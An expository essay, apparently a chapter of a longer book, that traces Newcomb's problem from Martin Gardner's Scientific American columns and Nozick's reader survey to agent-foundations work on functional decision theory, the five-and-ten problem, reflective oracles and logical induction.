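Gardner's column on Newcomb's problem, published in Scientific American in July 1973, begins with the dilemma of free will. If the past determines everything you do, Gardner finds it hard to avoid fatalism or to justify blaming anybody. If nothing in the past determines your actions, they look haphazard, as if a coin-tossing device in your head chose them, and that is not what people mean by freedom. He contrasts the determinist John Dewey with William James, who thought that even God knew the future only in part. Immanuel Kant, he adds, accepted both ways of looking at human behaviour and thought that nobody could reconcile them. Gardner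 then says that philosophers have been wrestling with prediction paradoxes, and that some of these are best treated as games with a table of payoffs, but at this point he includes no announced forecasts like the one in the card bet.

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented this game in 1960 while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. The mathematician Martin David Kruskal passed it to Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, who published it in 1969 and wrote "I wish it were mine".

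Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains either a million dollars or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box 2. A being whose forecasts are almost always correct has already predicted your choice. If it predicted that you would take only box 2, it put the million there. If it predicted that you would take both, or decide by tossing a coin, it left box 2 empty. You know all this, but you don't know what it predicted.

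| | It predicted box 2 only | It predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking only box 2 uses expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026) writes it out for a predictor that is right with probability $p$. Taking box 2 is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ on average, and taking both is worth $1{,}000\,p + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)$. Box 2 alone is better if

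$$2{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}001{,}000, \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.5005.$$

The predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss for taking box 2 alone to have the higher expected payoff. At the 90 per cent accuracy that Gardner uses, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking box 2 alone and $101,000 for taking both boxes.

The case for taking both boxes is that the million is already there or it isn't. In each column of the table, taking both gives you $1,000 more, so decision theorists say it dominates taking only box 2. Nozick imagines a friend sitting behind box 2, whose far side is transparent. Whatever your friend sees, he wants you to take both. But if he had watched many earlier players, he would bet at high odds that taking both will get you only $1,000.

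A correct forecast is always possible in this game, unlike in Gardner's card bet, because you can't see the forecast before you choose. If your side of box 2 were transparent too, you could decide to take both boxes when you saw the million and only box 2 when it was empty, and the predictor would be wrong either way.

Gardner reports that Nozick rather halfheartedly recommended taking both boxes unless the predictor is certain to be right. Nozick was unhappy, though, that the tiniest chance of error should reverse the answer. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit recommended taking only box 2, even if the predictor sometimes errs. They denied that your choice causes the million to be there, but argued that you should act as if it did, because you can't outwit the predictor without knowing what it predicted.

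Newcomb, who also favoured taking only box 2, objected to the idea that the choice affects the past. In his example, box 2 contains a slip with a large number on it, and you get the million if the number is prime. The predictor has written a prime only if it expects you to take box 2 alone. Newcomb argued that choosing a box surely can't make a number prime. Nozick replied that believers in backward causation needn't claim that it can, since they think your choice affects which number the predictor wrote down.

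### The readers vote

Gardner packed the readers' letters into a carton and left it on Nozick's desk. Nozick went through more than 650 pages and wrote the guest column for March 1974, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. He counted the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox:

| Readers' answer | Letters |
|---|---|
| Take only box 2 | 89 |
| Take both boxes | 37 |
| Cheat in some way | 5 |
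| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 |
| The predictor cannot exist, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction | 4 |

People who write to magazines about paradoxes are not a random sample, and Nozick's friends and students had divided almost evenly. Some letter writers tried to avoid the dilemma. One said that before choosing, he would sell the contents of whatever he chose to a bystander for $10,000. Isaac Asimov, who called himself a determinist, said he would take both boxes to show his willingness to gamble on free will, and thought this was worth losing the million.

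Many readers objected to the argument for taking both boxes, saying that dominance applies only if the probability that the million is there doesn't depend on your choice. Nozick had considered this rule in his original paper and rejected it because of an example about an inherited disease.

Nozick imagines a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and tends to make them scholarly. T did not carry it. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he reasons that an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice changes how likely the man should think it is that S was his father, but not who his father was. Nozick concludes that dominance fails only if your action influences the facts, not if it is merely evidence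 about them.

This is a strong reason to distrust the rule, though it doesn't show that you should take both boxes. Nozick warned against settling a hard case by pointing to an easy one, since whatever makes the case hard might also change the answer. It might matter here that the gene produces a general leaning towards scholarship, whereas Newcomb's predictor is supposed to anticipate your decision, including any clever argument that leads you to it. Some readers went further and said that the game was equivalent to one in which you choose first and openly. Nozick replied that they, too, needed to explain why the original case seems less clear than theirs.

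Another group of readers based their answer on when the predictor had made its forecast. They would take both boxes if it had done so before they heard of the problem, because none of their thinking could have affected the forecast. If it made the forecast after they had begun to think, they would try hard to settle on box 2 alone, so that the predictor could detect this. Some hoped to change their minds at the last moment and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor, since a good one would foresee the change of mind. But these readers had noticed that deliberation can itself be a cause of the forecast, an idea that is much more important in later decision theories.

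Nozick did not think the letters had solved the problem. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* reports that many people now consider it solved because of a 2013 paper by David Wolpert and Gregory Benford. Wolpert and Benford argue that the story does not fully specify the probabilities, so the two camps are playing different games, each with a clear best choice. This explains how both calculations can be correct. It is less help to someone standing in front of the boxes, who still has to decide which game she is in, and the two camps were more or less arguing about that question.

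### Gardner's impossible predictor

When Gardner reprinted the columns in 1986, he sympathised with the readers who said that the predictor cannot exist. He compared the predictor to Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves everyone who does not shave himself, and no one else. Such a barber would shave himself if and only if he did not, so he cannot exist. Gardner thought that having a flawless argument for taking one box and another for taking two likewise showed that no such predictor can exist, even one that is right only 51 per cent of the time. Faced with the choice, he would suspect a hoax or a badly run experiment and take both boxes.

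He conceded that he might take only box 2 if he could persuade himself that the predictor was real, though he thought this would be "logically irrational". He compared the problem to being asked to put 91 eggs into 13 boxes, seven to a box, after being told that an experiment had supposedly proved 91 to be prime. He would get a million dollars for each egg left over, or ten cents if there were none. Since 91 is 7 times 13, he would fill the boxes, take the ten cents and not worry about it.

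The barber is a poor comparison for Newcomb's predictor. The barber's description contradicts itself as soon as you ask whether he shaves himself, without raising any question about what he should do. Newcomb's predictor leads only to conflicting advice, which may mean that one of the arguments has a hidden flaw. Gardner explains that forecasts break down because they interact with the event, which fits the lights and the announced bath much better than a box you can't see into.

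A 51 per cent predictor is also easy to find. Of the 126 readers who chose one of the two options, 89 chose box 2 alone, so a predictor that forecast this for everybody would have been right about 71 per cent of the time. Such a predictor would give you no reason to leave box 1 behind, because it would put the million in box 2 for everyone. If a predictor is right about a fraction $a$ of those who take one box and a fraction $b$ of those who take both, box 2 alone has the higher expected value only if $a + b > 1.001$, and for this one $a + b$ is exactly 1. But the readers, Asimov among them, had announced their choices in writing, so a predictor who had read their letters could do far better, provided they acted as they said they would.

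Gardner did not think that Newcomb's problem settled whether the future is determined. In *Mystérium svobodné vůle* he follows Kant in holding that human beings cannot solve the problem of free will, and perhaps cannot even state it properly. He regards free will as another name for consciousness, and can't imagine having one without the other. He rejects the view that an action is free if its causes lie inside the person. A clockwork turtle moves by its own mechanism, unlike a toy turtle pulled on a string, but nobody would say it has free will. He doesn't think quantum mechanics explains free will either, because a random event in the brain would be no more a free choice than the spin of a roulette wheel.

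In a 1998 remark quoted in Math Horizons (2014), Gardner counted himself among the "mysterians", who believe that no computer of a kind we know how to build will ever become self-aware. In the earlier chapter he had said that he had no firm opinion on whether a computer or robot might one day acquire free will. His puzzle with the lights works either way. A computer with no will cannot correctly predict its own green light, so your inability to win the card bet is not evidence that you have free will.

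## Which of these puzzles return in agent foundations?

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what it is for an agent to reason and choose well, including an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and from LessWrong, a forum where its researchers try out ideas. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, and her own decision is one of the facts about it. Most decision theory describes agents like Alexei. Gardner's prisoner is more like Emmy, because his conclusion about the hanging affects whether it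 will surprise him.

Emmy can encounter predictors, work out her own choice before she makes it, and hear statements about her own beliefs. Gardner's readers knew similar problems, but that doesn't mean agent foundations got them from him.

### A copy of you inside the predictor

After Gardner's columns, philosophers sorted the arguments about Newcomb's problem into two theories. Under causal decision theory, you should do whatever has the best expected consequences, which means taking both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, you should do whatever would be the best news to learn you had done, which means taking only box 2. A variant of Nozick's example of the scholar and his deadly gene is a problem for the evidential theory. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them cancer. Learning that you smoke would be bad news, so under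 the evidential theory you should give up a harmless pleasure.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, want an agent that takes one box and also smokes. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and tell the agent to choose the output that would have the best results if every computation of that function gave it. Two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. A good predictor has likewise computed your function in advance, so if you imagine your function giving "one box", you must imagine the predictor's model of you giving the same answer. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. The lesion doesn't compute your function, so your chance of cancer is the same whether you imagine yourself smoking or not, and you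 have no reason to avoid smoking.

Nozick had asked the one-boxers to explain how the predictor differs from the gene, and this is a real answer. A causal decision theorist should also see some difference. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she would bind herself to take one box, because that would cause the million to be there, but she would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke.

The causal theorist's best reply comes from the philosopher James Joyce, whom Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in his 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In Joyce's example, Rachel takes the extra thousand, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the predictor knew her type and never put the million there for her, so a thousand dollars was the most she could get. Rachel may wish she were Irene's type, but that is a wish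 for Irene's options, and she can still think Irene chose badly. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, and that Rachel was free to make the same one.

The disagreement is sharper when both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the thousand behind even if they could see the million, because only agents who would do this are likely to find the million there. They would also refuse a blackmailer who demands $1,000, threatens a loss of $1,000,000, and writes only to people he expects to pay. If he wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. Their agent refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows that he has misjudged her and that she will lose $1,000,000. They admit that these conclusions are odd. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018),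 accepts that one-boxers end up richer but still thinks it is rational to take both boxes.

The argument for functional decision theory is good on which kind of agent to build, but weaker on what to do once you can see the money. The theory also lacks a general method for working out which facts depend on your decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares list this as an open problem. It is a large one, because real cases are rarely as clear as two calculators doing the same sum.

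Some predictors also tell you what they predict, as in Gardner's puzzles. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if you always do as predicted, such a predictor can control you by choosing which forecast to announce. You can defend yourself by choosing your responses in advance. If you would take one box whatever you heard, "one box" is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that stays true once you hear it.

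### The debt to Gardner

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a forerunner of functional decision theory, has a section called "Gardner's Prime Newcomb Problem" and cites Gardner's column of March 1974. The section title credits Gardner with the prime-number version, which was Newcomb's own. Yudkowsky also attributes to Gardner a quotation that is not in the column, so he may have worked from a reprint or from someone else's account.

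The puzzle is a good test for Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. His 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that you should choose as though you controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Anyone who says this must explain why choosing a box doesn't make a number prime. A functional decision theorist can adapt Nozick's answer, that only the predictor's choice of number depends on your choice of box.

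Yudkowsky credits Nozick's 1969 paper for Newcomb's problem itself. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Nozick but not Gardner, as do Demski and Garrabrant. The 2008 essay names neither Nozick nor Gardner and refers to "Newcomb's original essay", though Newcomb never published one. Gardner said that his second column on the problem brought him more mail than any other, so some of these researchers may have first learned of the problem through him or his readers. The citations support only a small influence from Gardner, through one variant that he didn't invent.

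### Five dollars or ten

Even without a predictor, an agent that can reason about itself may fail at a very easy choice. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the general situation, in which an AI has its own source code *S* and a record of everything it has observed, and must choose an output. Its choice will be whatever *S* produces, but the instruction "run *S*" doesn't help it decide.

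Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. You may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and you care only about money. To compare the two, you have to consider what would happen if you took the five. If you already know that you won't, the probability of taking it is zero, and the usual formula for a conditional probability gives

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{take } 5) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and take } 5)}{P(\text{take } 5)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

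An agent that uses logic instead of probabilities can do worse. Let $A$ be the bill it takes and $U$ the money it gets, so $U$ always equals $A$. The agent knows its own program and the rules of the game. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if $A = 5$ then $U = x$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

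You would expect it to find no such proof, but with enough time it does, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable". Löb's theorem says of any sufficiently strong formal system that

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

In words, if the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$ itself. Let $P$ be the sentence "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$".

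1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
2. It then gets five dollars, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It does not take the ten, so "if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$" is true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false first part is always true.
4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning about its own program, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove $P$.
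5. It finds the proof of $P$ and takes the five.

The agent has made no logical mistake. It takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten yields nothing, and that conclusion is true only because it takes the five. Since it never takes the ten, it never learns otherwise. The prisoner's proof, by contrast, helps make its own conclusion false. Demski and Garrabrant cite earlier work in agent foundations for their problem, so its resemblance to Gardner's puzzle is not evidence that they drew on it.

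Having the agent look for short proofs first works here, because the proof that ten dollars is ten dollars is very short, but in a world that is harder to analyse the misleading proof can be the shorter one. Another repair is to make the agent take each action with a small probability, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. Sooner or later it takes the ten and finds that it gets ten dollars. The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case. Demski and Garrabrant suggest the rule that an agent too sure of its next action should take a different one, which makes it a bit like Gardner's lights.

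Exploring in this way can mislead you, because unpredictable actions can have different consequences from predictable ones. Suppose you apply for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. He can't foresee a theft you commit at random, so he may hire you, and you may find that stealing is profitable. If you then adopt stealing as your normal policy, he will foresee it and won't hire you.

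One can also weaken the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or belief. In the case of knowledge, if the agent knows "if I know $P$, then $P$" for every $P$, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every $P$, including the false ones. Kaplan and Montague's paradox of the knower uses much the same assumptions. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction, though a consistent logic doesn't by itself determine which bill the agent should take.

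### Deliberation and self-prediction

Philosophers had disagreed for decades about whether people can assign probabilities to their own options while still deciding. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a model of a decision should contain no such probabilities. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction. If you know the payoffs and are certain that you will choose rationally, you can deduce that you'll take the ten. Taking the five is then no longer possible for you, so a rule of preferring the ten excludes nothing.

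A second argument uses bets, which philosophers often treat as a measure of belief. Suppose I sell you a ticket that pays a dollar if you go for a walk, and you don't much mind whether you go. You should be willing to pay anything up to a dollar, because you can buy the ticket and then take the walk. I therefore can't infer from the price how likely you thought the walk was before I made the offer. This is a weak argument for Levi's side, since it may show only that bets are a bad way to measure this belief.

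Joyce, who invented Rachel and Irene, disagreed. He argued that a deliberating agent can have beliefs about what she will do, though these beliefs are unusual because they help to make themselves true. If becoming confident that she will take the ten is part of making up her mind, she doesn't need independent evidence that she will.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) gives a case in which such beliefs make you regret either choice. You may take one of two closed boxes, and a predictor has put $1,000 in the one it thinks you will leave. The predictor only has to do better than chance, so suppose it is right 60 per cent of the time. Once you have decided on box A, you should think it 60 per cent likely that the money is in box B, and regret your decision before opening anything. If you switch to B, the same reasoning favours A. Levi could reply that you have stopped deliberating by the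 time you feel the regret, but if you can foresee it, it is hard to say why you must ignore it while you deliberate.

Levi's ban would have to be designed into a machine. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own program and inputs already knows what it will do. The designer would have to prevent the agent from finding out, and epsilon-exploration is one attempt at that.

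### Answering at random

Demski and Garrabrant also imagine having to map a road that is still being built. The builders will see your map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map can be right, for the same reason that no card wins Gardner's bet. A similar problem can arise when two computer programs play Matching Pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

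*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The program *M* may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

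Now suppose *M* queries the oracle about whether *M* will output 1 with a probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle always answers "yes", *M* always outputs 0, so "yes" was wrong. If it always answers "no", *M* always outputs 1, so "no" was wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, *M* outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, and the rules then allow either answer.

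The oracle can also handle the stricter contrarian, whose behaviour jumps at ½ so that no announced probability is correct, because it never has to announce a number and can mix its answers at the jump. It still couldn't win Gardner's bet, since *M* does the opposite of each individual answer. The oracle avoids contradiction only because the question was about a probability.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that causal decision theorists who use such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows heads half the time. No ordinary program can compute the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gets closer to something one could run. A program can approximate its strategies better and better, though there may be no way to tell when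 the current answer is final. Some of these strategies approach an equilibrium even when the players begin without knowing the rules of the game.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory centred on self-prediction. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, using hypotheses about a whole universe that contains them. An agent can therefore treat what it learns about itself as evidence about others. If two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theorists betray each other because neither choice affects the other, but these agents cooperate because each expects its copy to choose as it does. The theory draws on Spohn's later work, which allows for dependence between people's decisions, and uses reflective oracles to keep the agents' predictions of one another consistent.

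Similar oracles can therefore support betrayal or cooperation, depending on how the agents evaluate their options. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an assumption of similarity needn't be built into the agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so a reasoner that favours simple hypotheses will expect some similarity from the start. But their agents reason evidentially, so Nozick's example of the gene is still a challenge to the theory. The agents also settle on whatever they believe is best, and an agent's beliefs about an action it never takes can stay wrong, as they did for the agent with the five-dollar bill.

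### The hanging itself

The unexpected hanging appears by name in work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats each statement as a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability as the price of that share. The paper requires that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss, and shows that a computer program can meet this requirement.

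The reasoner can then consider sentences about its own prices. Let $\mathbb{P}_n$ be its probabilities on day $n$, and let

$$\chi_n \leftrightarrow \big(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 0.8\big).$$

If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share is worth a dollar, so a trader that has spotted the pattern buys. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the trader sells. Over time, the price for each new sentence of this kind approaches 80 cents. The longer paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), explains that a stable price exists because each trader's purchases must vary continuously with the price, so each trader has some price at which it stops buying. Simon's theorem about election forecasts uses continuity in the same way.

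Garrabrant and colleagues say that these sentences are perhaps closest to the "unexpected hanging", because each is true exactly when the reasoner thinks it unlikely. The comparison is loose, because the prisoner's beliefs affect only whether the hanging is a surprise, not whether it happens. The sentences also involve no week of days to eliminate. They are more like Gardner's red and green lights, with a probability in place of a yes or no.

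Their result about self-trust is closer to the prisoner's problem, because backward elimination assumes that he can rely on what he will believe later in the week. Ideally, a reasoner would accept that if it later gives a statement a probability above $p$, the statement has at least probability $p$. This fails for the statement "I will later give this a probability below $p$", because learning that its later probability is above $p$ shows that it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues can prove only a weaker principle, in which the reasoner learns its later probabilities approximately. Their guarantees also concern the long run, so they don't cover reasoning over a single week like the prisoner's.

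They don't cite Gardner, though the name they use may owe something to him, since he helped popularise the hanging version. Apart from forum posts, little else in this field discusses the hanging. The LessWrong post *bounded surprise exam paradox* applies the puzzle to reasoners with limited powers, and one commenter asks what happens if working out which day the exam falls on takes up part of the day.

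Another LessWrong post, *The Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, gives "unexpected" a series of meanings, each defined in terms of the one before. Each meaning excludes one more day, but the prisoner's argument requires a meaning that refers to itself, and none of these does. In the comments, one reader sketches a construction like Fitch's and also finds the judge's statement false.
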